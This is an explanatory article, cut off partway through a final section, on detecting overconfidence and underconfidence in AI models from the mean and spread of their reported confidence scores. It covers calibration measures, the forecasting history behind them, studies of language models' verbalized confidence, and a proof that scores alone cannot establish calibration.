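# Detecting overconfidence and underconfidence in AI models from the mean and spread of their reported confidence

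## Reported confidence, calibration, and what the mean and spread measure

Many AI systems report a confidence with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the answer is correct. Operators use this number to sort answers, for example by accepting one at 0.97, sending one at 0.70 to a reviewer and discarding one at 0.40. The sorting is less reliable when the model is overconfident, meaning that its answers are correct less often than its confidence implies, or underconfident, meaning that they are correct more often.

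Finding out whether a model is overconfident or underconfident requires labels, which record whether each answer was correct. Every answer comes with a confidence score, but somebody has to look up the reference, redo the calculation or wait for the outcome to label it. An operator may therefore have many thousands of scores and a few dozen labels, or no labels for the kind of question that came in this week. The operator can always calculate the mean and spread of the scores, but whether these reveal anything about overconfidence depends on how they relate to correctness.

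Confidence scores can be obtained in several ways. A developer can ask a language model to state a percentage with its answer, which is called verbalized confidence. Language models also compute a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) in an answer, and software can combine these probabilities into a single score. A developer can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and use the share of matching answers as the score, so 17 matching answers out of 20 give 0.85. The mean and spread are calculated the same way for all three kinds of score.

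Take a model that has answered 200 questions, with confidence 0.95 on 100 answers, 0.85 on 60 and 0.60 on the other 40. The mean is

(100 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.85.

For the spread, take each score's distance from 0.85, square it and average the squares. The scores of 0.95 lie 0.10 above the mean, the scores of 0.85 lie on it, and the scores of 0.60 lie 0.25 below it, so the variance is

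(100 × 0.01 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 0.0625) / 200 = 0.0175,

and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 0.13. Half the answers carry a score of 0.95 or more, which makes the ceiling rate at that threshold 50%. None of this required a label, and the same 200 scores are compatible with very different accuracies.

### Calibration and its measures

Write C for the confidence of an answer, and let Y equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated when

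E[Y | C] = C,

which means that among all answers with confidence c, a share c is correct. The psychologists Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, explained the idea with a person who assigns a probability of .8 to many statements. If 80% of them prove true, the person is calibrated; if 70% do, overconfident; if 95% do, underconfident. One false statement at .7 proves nothing against the person who made it. Calibration is a property of collections of answers.

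The simplest summary of miscalibration is the mean gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

mean gap = E[C] − E[Y].

A positive gap indicates overconfidence and a negative gap underconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which psychology undergraduates read personality-test profiles of hospital patients and judged whether each patient was a psychiatric or a medical case. Their mean confidence was 0.78 and their accuracy was 0.70, a gap of +0.08. On the easy profiles, Oskamp's judges had a mean confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.87, a gap of −0.04. In an overall mean gap, overconfidence on some items offsets underconfidence on others.

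Expected calibration error (ECE) stops most of this netting. In the procedure that *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lays out, an evaluator cuts the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, sorts the answers into bins by their confidence, and compares mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × | confₖ − accₖ |.

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and confₖ and accₖ are the bin's mean confidence and accuracy. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), ECE is the calibration measure that scientific publications usually report, though the largest single gap may matter more than the average in risk-averse applications. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that because ECE drops the sign of each gap, a value above zero can reflect a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence.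 ECE also depends on the number of bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) cautions that where accuracy is high, a predictor with uniformly high confidence can get a misleadingly low ECE. For example, a model that is right 96% of the time and reports 0.97 for every answer has an ECE of 0.01, but its scores cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

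ECE is never smaller than the absolute mean gap. The mean gap is the weighted average of the bins' signed gaps, Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (confₖ − accₖ). ECE averages the same gaps with the minus signs removed. Positive and negative gaps can offset each other in the first sum and cannot in the second, so

ECE ≥ | E[C] − E[Y] |,

with equality when no two bins err in opposite directions. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves a bound of this kind without bins, and its proof splits the mean gap by outcome. Let o be the mean confidence on wrong answers, u the mean shortfall from 1 on correct answers, and a the accuracy. Then the mean gap equals o(1 − a) − ua. A large mean gap therefore guarantees a large ECE, while a small one may only show that the two products are nearly equal.

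Oskamp's data illustrate the bound because his calibration score, like ECE, was a weighted average of absolute gaps. He gave one group of undergraduates rules for reading the profiles, to raise their accuracy, and showed another group their own calibration results, to correct their confidence.

| Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Mean gap | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training, before | .78 | .67 | +.11 | .17 |
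| Accuracy training, after | .78 | .73 | +.05 | .10 |
| Calibration training, before | .78 | .68 | +.10 | .15 |
| Calibration training, after | .74 | .68 | +.06 | .11 |

The calibration score is larger than the mean gap in every row. The first group's gap fell by more than half while its mean confidence stayed at .78, so anyone who tracked only that mean would have missed the improvement.

Measuring calibration in bins also takes many labels. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who says .2 when the correct probability is .35 and .8 when it is .7. In their preliminary results, this assessor had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test.

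Two further measures complete the set. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

Brier score = E[(C − Y)²],

and runs from 0, for certainty that always proves justified, to 1. It penalizes both miscalibration and a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination concerns only the second of these. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

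AUROC = P(C₁ > C₀) + ½ P(C₁ = C₀),

where C₁ is the confidence of the correct answer and C₀ that of the wrong one. Only the order of the scores matters here. If a developer halved every score, AUROC would stay where it was and calibration would collapse.

### What calibration implies for the two statistics

If a model is calibrated, then E[Y | C] = C. Averaging both sides over all answers gives E[Y] = E[C], so accuracy equals mean confidence, and m can denote both. For the 200 answers, calibration would imply an accuracy of 85%.

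The spread takes one more step. Among answers with confidence c, a share c has Y = 1, so the product CY averages c × c. Over all answers, then, E[CY] = E[C²], and the covariance of confidence and correctness is

Cov(C,Y) = E[CY] − E[C]E[Y] = E[C²] − m² = Var(C).

It follows that Cov(C,Y) / Var(C) = 1. This ratio is the slope of the least-squares line of correctness against confidence. With a slope of 1, accuracy on the line rises by 35 percentage points as confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.95. With a slope of 0.5, it would rise by only 17.5 points, and the confidence scores would be too far apart, differing by twice as much as accuracy does.

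Weather forecasters' probabilities have been wrong in both level and slope. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities for 1,095 predictions of rain or snow, and Lichtenstein and colleagues report that these probabilities were too high across most of the scale. In a 1962 set of 4,138 precipitation forecasts, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high. The first error moves the mean away from the observed frequency, while the second widens the spread and can leave the mean nearly unchanged.

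For the Brier score, the useful formula is the covariance decomposition that the psychologist Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, set out:

Brier score = Var(C) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(C,Y) + (mean gap)².

He called the property behind the last term calibration-in-the-large, because it compares the averages of the whole collection and ignores the individual levels of confidence. Under calibration the mean gap is zero and the covariance equals Var(C). Since Y takes only the values 0 and 1, its variance is m(1 − m). Substituting these gives

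expected Brier score = m(1 − m) − Var(C).

For the 200 answers, this is 0.1275 − 0.0175 = 0.11. If the model had reported 0.85 on every answer and been right 85% of the time, it would also have been calibrated, but its score would have been 0.1275. So among calibrated models with the same mean confidence, those whose confidence varies more score better.

This result explains why the spread is appealing as a label-free statistic. Yates regarded the covariance as the core of forecasting skill, and showed that it equals Var(Y) times the difference between the mean forecast when the event happens and the mean forecast when it does not. Computing that difference normally requires labels, but under calibration Var(C) equals the covariance, so the scores are enough. For the 200 answers, mean confidence would be 0.0175 / 0.1275, or about 0.14, higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. This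 calculation assumes calibration, which is what an operator wants to check.

People's forecasts can be far from calibrated. Yates asked 38 volunteers from two Michigan universities for the probability that the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. The variance of a volunteer's forecasts averaged .0379. If the forecasts had been calibrated, their variance would have equaled their covariance with the outcomes. But forecasts averaged only .074 higher for games the home team won than for games it lost. Since home teams won 65% of the games, the average covariance was about .017, so more than half of the variance was excess by the standard of calibration. Only nine of the volunteers did better than a person who gave the home team's overall winning rate for every game.

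### Spread as a property of the scores alone

Statisticians who study forecasts distinguish sharpness from calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distributions and treat it as "a property of the forecasts only", whereas calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Sharpness without calibration has no merit, because anyone can produce it by reporting extreme numbers.

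Their paper deals with continuous quantities such as wind speed, where a sharp forecast covers a narrow range. For a yes-or-no outcome, a sharp forecast lies close to 0 or 1, and the standard deviation of confidence captures only part of that. A model that reports 0.99 on every answer is very sharp and has a spread of zero. The average of C(1 − C), which is small when scores lie near the ends of the scale, makes the relation exact:

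E[C(1 − C)] = m(1 − m) − Var(C).

This holds for any set of scores, calibrated or not, and the right-hand side is the expected Brier score of a calibrated model with those scores. Scores can therefore be sharp because their mean is near 1 or because their spread is wide, and we can't tell whether scores with a narrow spread are sharp or blunt without knowing their mean.

The mean also limits how large the spread can be. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so C² is at most C, and Var(C) is at most m(1 − m). The standard deviation can reach 0.36 when the mean is 0.85, but only 0.10 when the mean is 0.99, so some of the narrowness at the top of the scale comes from this limit. The variance reaches the limit only when every score is 0 or 1. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) shows that a perfect forecaster's probabilities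 vary exactly as much as the outcomes do. For an accuracy of 85%, that means a standard deviation of 0.36. The standard deviation of the 200 scores is 0.13. This difference measures distance from perfect foresight, and a calibrated model may still fall short because the questions are hard to tell apart.

Zero spread, at the other end of the range, is also compatible with calibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts, the meteorologists' term for calibrated ones, are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative. When considering how to train people, Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that a trainee could achieve excellent calibration by answering every question with the overall success rate, which would convey nothing about any particular case.

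### Origins in weather forecasting and psychology

Most of these ideas come from meteorology. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, graded 1,951 of his own predictions by how sure he was, and found that 98.5% of those he had called almost certain came true, against 78.7% of those he had called doubtful. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) so that forecasters would gain nothing by misstating their beliefs. His version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. He also saw that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each part of the scale, as well as how well forecast and observed frequencies agree. A. H. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divided the score into the uncertainty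 of the events, the reliability of the forecasts and their resolution, which is how far the observed frequencies differ from one level of forecast to another. In a calibrated model the reliability term is zero and the resolution equals Var(C). Yates's decomposition rearranged the score into means, variances and a covariance, and he complained that psychologists attended to calibration and neglected everything else. By then psychologists had run many experiments, most of which found overconfidence, but weather forecasters were a striking exception. In Weather Bureau data from 1967 and 1968, their stated chance of precipitation in the nearest period differed from the observed frequency by only .03 on average.

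The psychologists' experiments also tested how the distribution of confidence scores changes with difficulty. Their subjects chose between two answers and gave a probability from .5 to 1. To stay calibrated, a person must use .5 and .6 often and .9 and 1.0 rarely on hard questions, and do the reverse on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people shifted their responses in the right direction, but not far enough. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments, mean confidence and accuracy correlated at .91, yet accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while mean confidence ranged only from .65 to .86. The least knowledgeable subjects had a mean confidence of .82 on the easy questions, where they were right 85% of the time, and .68 on the hard ones, where they were right 34% of the time.

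## The case for treating high, narrowly spread confidence as a warning

The subjects in those experiments lowered their confidence on hard questions, but by too little. Some language models hardly lower theirs at all. This observation motivates the simplest way to use the mean and spread without labels, which is to suspect overconfidence when nearly all of a model's scores are high and close together.

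In most real work, some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 60% chance on the other half. If its reported confidence matched those chances, it would have a mean of 0.795 and a standard deviation of 0.195. If the model instead reports 0.95 on every question, it is probably not tracking its errors, and an operator who accepts every answer above 0.90 will accept all of the wrong ones.

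A constant score can be calibrated, as it is for a trainee who always reports the overall success rate, but the right constant depends on the mix of questions. In this example it is 0.795 when half of the questions are easy, 0.89 when three quarters are, and 0.70 when one quarter are. If a model gives every question the same score and is calibrated on one mix, it will be miscalibrated on the others.

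The height of the scores matters because accuracy cannot exceed 1. For a mean confidence of m,

m − 1 ≤ mean gap ≤ m.

Even without labeled data, we know that a model with a mean confidence of 0.97 can be underconfident by at most 3 percentage points overall, but overconfident by as many as 97. The high mean therefore rules out serious underconfidence overall. It does not show that the model is overconfident, since its accuracy may also be 97%.

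### The usual flags

The simplest confidence flag marks a model as suspect when its confidence scores have a high mean and a low standard deviation, for example a mean above 0.90 and a standard deviation below 0.05. It is meant to catch models that give about the same high number to everything. A few extreme scores can make it miss such a model, because the standard deviation squares each score's distance from the mean. If a model reports 1.00 on 95 answers and 0 on five, the standard deviation is 0.22, even though 95 of the 100 scores are identical. The ceiling rate catches this case because it measures the share of scores above a cut-off, however far below it the rest fall.

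The score a model reports most often need not be near the top of the scale. If a model reports 0.85 almost every time, its ceiling rate at 0.95 is zero, but the share of its most common value is high. The number of distinct values can identify a model that only ever uses one or two scores, but a few stray scores are enough to raise the count. The table compares the 200 answers from the earlier example with three other sets of scores.

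| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Ceiling rate at 0.95 | Distinct values | Share of most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 100 answers, 0.85 on 60, 0.60 on 40 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| 1.00 on 95 answers, 0 on 5 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 95% | 2 | 95% |
| 0.85 on 92 answers, one each at 0.81–0.84 and 0.86–0.89 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0% | 9 | 92% |
| 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 on 20 answers each | 0.97 | 0.01 | 100% | 5 | 20% |

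Every threshold in such a rule is a convention. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, rejects a set of scores as degenerate if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the scores fall on one side of 0.50. Neither number follows from the definition of calibration. The 200 answers narrowly pass the first test but fail the second, because every score is at least 0.60, even though they may be perfectly calibrated. The meaning of 0.50 also depends on the question format, since a blind guess has a 0.50 chance of being right on a two-choice question but only a 0.10 chance on a ten-choice one.

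Moving a threshold slightly can greatly change the measured rate when scores cluster on round numbers. If the operator of the 200-answer model moved the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.96, the ceiling rate would fall from 50% to zero.

### Evidence that scores pile up at the top

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) prompted five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, to answer questions from eight datasets and state their confidence. Most scores were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of 5. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3, so for these models, high, narrowly spread confidence did accompany heavy miscalibration.

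Xiong and colleagues also found a case where high, narrowly spread confidence came with fairly good calibration. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, it reported 100% confidence in every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.064, compared with 0.31 under a plain prompt. They explain that this kind of prompt improved calibration by raising accuracy while confidence stayed between 80% and 100%, and that the model did not get better at judging individual answers.

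Cacioli measured how common saturation is among small open-weight models. Seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and were instructed in a short prompt to state their confidence afterwards as a percentage. Cacioli had preregistered a prediction that the average ceiling rate at 95% would exceed 60%. The average was 91.7%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never reported confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers.

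Ceiling rates this high guarantee a high mean confidence. Even if every score at the ceiling had been exactly 95% and every other score zero, the seven means would have averaged 0.917 × 95% = 87%. Cacioli reports accuracies of 59% to 76% for this prompt, so the models as a group were clearly overconfident, and flagging them for their ceiling rates would have been correct. Cacioli goes further and concludes that scores this uniform are invalid as a signal about individual answers. The study covers only small models, one kind of question and one minimal prompt, and Cacioli cites other researchers' finding that the larger Gemma 3 27B gives graded scores.

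The size of the error depends on the questions as well as the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, ran five small instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt and 500 examples for every combination. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice exam questions, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their mean verbalized confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B had the widest gap, with 16% accuracy and a mean confidence of about 0.94. Every model remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

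They also compared these statements with the probabilities that the models computed for their answer tokens. On MMLU-Pro, verbalized confidence exceeded mean token probability by 25 to 60 points, so it left out some of the uncertainty in the models' computations. On the four easier benchmarks, verbalized confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. Larger and newer models can also express more confidence than they have. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

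### Confidence that responds weakly to difficulty

Psychologists call the underlying pattern the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and gives way to underconfidence as they get easier. This happens whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favor a simple statistical explanation, in which difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through a noisy estimate of how hard the question is.

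In a test of 11 models on six sets of questions, the models reported 88% confidence overall and were right 79% of the time, a mean gap of +9 points. That average combines errors in both directions. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, while all but the smallest were consistently underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the actual probability for any guess. At a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual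 probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

From the hardest version to the easiest, accuracy rose by 82 points and confidence by 46, or about 0.56 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. If confidence rose in a straight line with accuracy between these two results, the models would be overconfident below about 66% accuracy and underconfident above it.

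The last column of the table gives the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which varied widely between models. A slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changed with difficulty, and a slope near 0 means that it fell about as much as difficulty rose.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Scores that are multiples of 5% | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 100% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
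| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 100% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 98.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 90.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 18.0% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 29.0% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

The flags are meant to catch models like Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence stayed at about the same high level whether the margin was one year or 20. GPT-4o is harder to catch because its mean confidence is only 5 points too high, even though its slope is 0.6. The five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the six chat models, so the hard-easy effect is much weaker in the more capable systems.

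The table also weakens the case for flagging a model because it uses few distinct values. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded nine in ten of its scores to a multiple of 5 and still had an ECE of 0.04. Rounding to the nearest multiple moves a score by at most 2.5 points, which is small compared with the gaps on MMLU-Pro. Coarse scores are a concern mainly when the model also gives the same scores to easy and hard questions.

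An older model's confidence also responds weakly to difficulty on school and university science questions. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three models on physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. Llama-3-70B answered 90.0% of the high-school biology questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.021, and 30.6% of the expert chemistry questions, with an ECE of 0.507. ECE is at least as large as the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the model's mean confidence must have been between 88% and 92% in biology and no higher than 81% in chemistry. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level in chemistry, which is likely at 31% accuracy, its mean confidence there was close to 81%. In that case, accuracy was 59 points lower in chemistry than in biology, but mean confidence was only about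 9 points lower.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows the same effect across a wider range of models by comparing standard and hard tasks. The mean gap across its 12 models was +0.20 on the standard tasks and +0.42 on the hard ones. The Claude model's gap went from −0.03 to +0.20.

A model trained to report confidence can still be overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model trained by reinforcement learning on both its answers and its confidence. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 points on the advanced problems of MinervaMath and by 52 points on the factual questions of NQOpen, but it was underconfident on the easier MATH-500. On the harder tasks, its confidence scores had collapsed onto a few extreme values. When a round of fine-tuning was added before the reinforcement learning, the scores spread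 out again and ECE on NQOpen fell from 0.52 to 0.31. The wider spread accompanied better calibration on NQOpen, though the error was still large.

### Underconfidence and scores crowded low

Low, narrowly spread confidence can likewise be a warning of underconfidence. By the bound above, a model with a mean of 0.30 can be overconfident by at most 30 points but underconfident by as many as 70. The question format can further limit how overconfident a model can be. A model that does no worse than guessing on four-choice questions is right at least 25% of the time, so if its scores cluster around 0.25, it cannot be overconfident overall, and if it does better than guessing, it is underconfident. The same holds at 0.50 for yes-or-no questions. A model that answers every forecasting question with a probability close to 50% is calibrated only if its answers are hardly better than coin flips.

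ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found crowding of this kind. They wrote 200 four-choice questions and put them to 15 models, three times each. A quarter of the questions were unknowable without having been present, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt explained that 25 means a random guess, and on these questions the models tended to report just that. They guessed correctly more often than one time in four, so they were underconfident. An operator might well prefer this error, since it sends a good answer to a reviewer instead of letting a bad one through, but it still wastes reviewers' time.

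An underconfident model's confidence scores can be widely spread. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score in the study, 0.103, and was right 76% of the time. It was underconfident on all four types of question, but its scores ranged over the whole scale and were clearly higher where it was more often right. None of the usual flags would detect this underconfidence. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a Brier score of 0.367 and an accuracy of 55%. Nearly all of its scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Two clusters so far apart give a large standard deviation, so a rule that flags a high mean with a low spread could miss the most miscalibrated of the 15 models.

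When capable models are underconfident, it is usually on easy questions. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, tested OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K, where it was right 96.7% of the time and reported a mean confidence of 84%. That mean looks moderately high, and an operator would not guess from it alone that the scores are too low.

Xu and colleagues had models estimate how many questions out of ten they could answer before answering any. With this method, Llama-3-70B got 90.0% of the college biology questions right and had an ECE of 0.171, or about 17 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 10 of those points, because the model was wrong on only 10% of the questions. At least 7 points must come from groups of questions on which its estimates were too low.

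Besides underrating single answers, models can underrate their general abilities. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that recent models guessed too low when asked to estimate their own scores on an index of AI capability. The frontier model Claude Fable 5.2 put itself at about the same level as Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Underrating its general abilities might lower a model's confidence in its answers, but the experiment did not measure that.

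### The objection from accurate models

A very accurate model should report high confidence with little spread. If it is right 99% of the time and calibrated, its mean confidence is 0.99, so at least 80% of its scores must be 0.95 or higher. If a fifth of them were below 0.95, the mean would be below 0.99 even if all the others were 1. A flag set at a ceiling rate of 60% would therefore go off for every excellent model on easy questions. Han and colleagues treat high confidence on all questions as necessary for calibration on GSM8K, where current models make almost no mistakes.

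The same researchers also tested the same models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that academics wrote to be too hard for the leading systems of the day. Their results illustrate the objection.

| Model | GSM8K: mean confidence | GSM8K: accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam: mean confidence | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 96.4% | 93% | 8.0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 96.2% | 96% | 13.4% |
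| o4-mini | 99% | 96.9% | 77% | 18.1% |
| o3 | 84% | 96.7% | 55% | 20.3% |

On the exam, o3-mini's mean confidence of 96% was 83 points too high, but the same mean would have been exactly right on GSM8K. Someone who saw only the confidence scores would have had almost no way to tell the two cases apart.

This is a serious objection to flagging a single batch of scores, but it can be answered well if the operator has two batches and knows that one is much harder. The strongest evidence of overconfidence or underconfidence is a confidence distribution that stays the same when the difficulty of the questions changes. Suppose a model's mean confidence is the same on both batches, but its accuracy differs by D. The gaps between mean confidence and accuracy then also differ by D, so at least one gap must be D/2 or more in size. If mean confidence is lower by d on the harder batch, the bound becomes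 (D − d)/2. For o1, accuracy fell by 88.4 points and mean confidence by 7, so one gap had to be at least about 41 points, and the gap on the exam was in fact 85. The operator needs a rough idea of how much harder the second batch is, perhaps from how people or other models do on it, but doesn't need labels for this model's answers.

More recent models have narrowed the gap on the exam mainly by answering more questions correctly. The most accurate model on Scale Labs' 2026 *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is right 54.8% of the time. If it reported o1's mean confidence of 93%, it would be 38 points overconfident, compared with o1's 85, even though it assigned confidence no differently. The leaderboard's calibration error resembles ECE but takes the root mean square of the gaps across bins, so large gaps count for more. The top model's error is 39. The next two models have almost the same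 accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. If the third model reported 100% on every answer, its error would be about 54, only slightly worse than its actual error.

Claude Opus 4.6 is also on that list. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's figures, it was right 34.4% of the time in its thinking mode, with a calibration error of 46. Scale Labs describes the errors of frontier models on the exam as systematic overconfidence. If that holds for Opus 4.6, the model was heavily overconfident on this exam, even though it was underconfident on every type of question in *ConfidenceBench*. However, the two tests used different prompts.

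A model can spread its confidence scores widely and still judge its answers poorly. On the exam, o3's scores covered the scale almost evenly, and its calibration error was 34, far lower than o1's 83. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's scores with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36, which is not significantly worse. The real scores were lower on average than o1's, and so closer to o3's accuracy of 20%, but accuracy was not strongly related to confidence. No check for high, narrow confidence would have flagged o3, even though its mean confidence was still 35 points too high.

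## The case that confidence scores alone cannot establish calibration

On average, OpenAI's o3-mini was as confident on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got most questions wrong, as on grade-school arithmetic, where it got almost all of them right. A short proof shows that no statistic computed from the scores alone can tell such cases apart, even if it uses their whole distribution.

### The proof

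The same confidence scores can come from a calibrated model or an overconfident one. Let c₁, …, cₙ be any scores that are not all zero. If each answer i is correct with probability cᵢ, then answers with confidence c are correct with probability c, so E[Y | C] = C and the model is calibrated. If every answer is instead wrong, accuracy is 0 and the mean gap equals the mean confidence, so the model is overconfident. Everything an operator could calculate from the scores, including the mean, the standard deviation, the ceiling rate and the full histogram, is the same in both cases. A rule that uses only the scores must give the same verdict in both, and that verdict will be wrong in at least one of them.

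*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines calibration by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones, which are generated by tossing a coin weighted by each score. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs of score and real outcome have the same distribution as the pairs of score and simulated outcome. The scores are enough to run the simulation, but the comparison also requires the real outcomes.

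Every possible pair of mean and standard deviation is therefore compatible with calibration. The only limit on the pair is that the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), where m is the mean. A model could be calibrated with a mean of 0.99 and almost no spread, or with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.50, where half of the scores are 0 and half are 1. The earlier bound on the mean gap, from m − 1 to m, cannot be tightened either. The gap is m − 1 when every answer is right and m when every answer is wrong, and both are possible with any set of scores.

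Software that estimates calibration error from scores has the same problem. If every score is 0.99, ECE is 0 when the model is calibrated and 0.99 when it is always wrong, so any single estimate must be off by at least 0.495 in one of the two cases. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves more generally that an estimate of ECE made without labels has a worst-case error of at least 0.5. This holds for estimates based on the agreement between repeated answers, and for estimates from a second language model, however capable, that is given only the questions and answers.

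These are worst cases, and real models are rarely wrong about everything. *The Verification Tax* also reports a test of three models on 14,042 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. Confidence predicted accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95. Its correlations with the size of the calibration gap were lower, at 0.39 to 0.53, and two of the three were not statistically significant. The paper calls these correlations near zero, which overstates the result. The data support the weaker claim that confidence predicts accuracy better than it predicts the size of the calibration gap.

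### Two models with the same 200 scores

Two models, A and B, could both report the scores from the earlier example of 200 answers but get different numbers right, so the scores alone cannot establish whether either model is calibrated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at confidence 0.95 | 95 of 100 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Correct at confidence 0.85 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
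| Correct at confidence 0.60 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 50% |
| Mean gap | 0 | +35 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while model B is heavily overconfident in every group. An operator who accepts every answer with a confidence of 0.95 would accept five wrong answers from model A and 40 from model B. A third model with the same scores could get all 200 answers right, which would make it underconfident by 15 points on average.

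Chance cannot explain a difference this large. If each answer were independently correct with probability equal to its confidence score, the number of correct answers would average 170, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.11), or about 4.7. About 95% of the time, the count would fall between 161 and 179. Model B's count of 100 is far below that range, but someone has to mark the answers to discover this.

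The usual flags treat the two models alike. A threshold of 0.90 on the mean passes both, and a threshold of 0.80 flags both.

A fair defense of the flags is that not all outcomes are equally likely. The small open-weight models in the previous section had very high ceiling rates and were clearly overconfident, so an operator who sees the same pattern in another small model on similar trivia has good reason to suspect overconfidence there too. This is consistent with the proof, because the suspicion relies on earlier tests with labels and is justified only to the extent that the new case resembles them.

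### Labels from elsewhere, and labels with errors

An operator often has more than scores. They may have labeled answers from last year, and they can read the new questions. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked whether this is enough. They considered the most favorable case, in which the operator knows the complete distribution of inputs and labels in the old data and of inputs in the new data, and lacks only the new labels.

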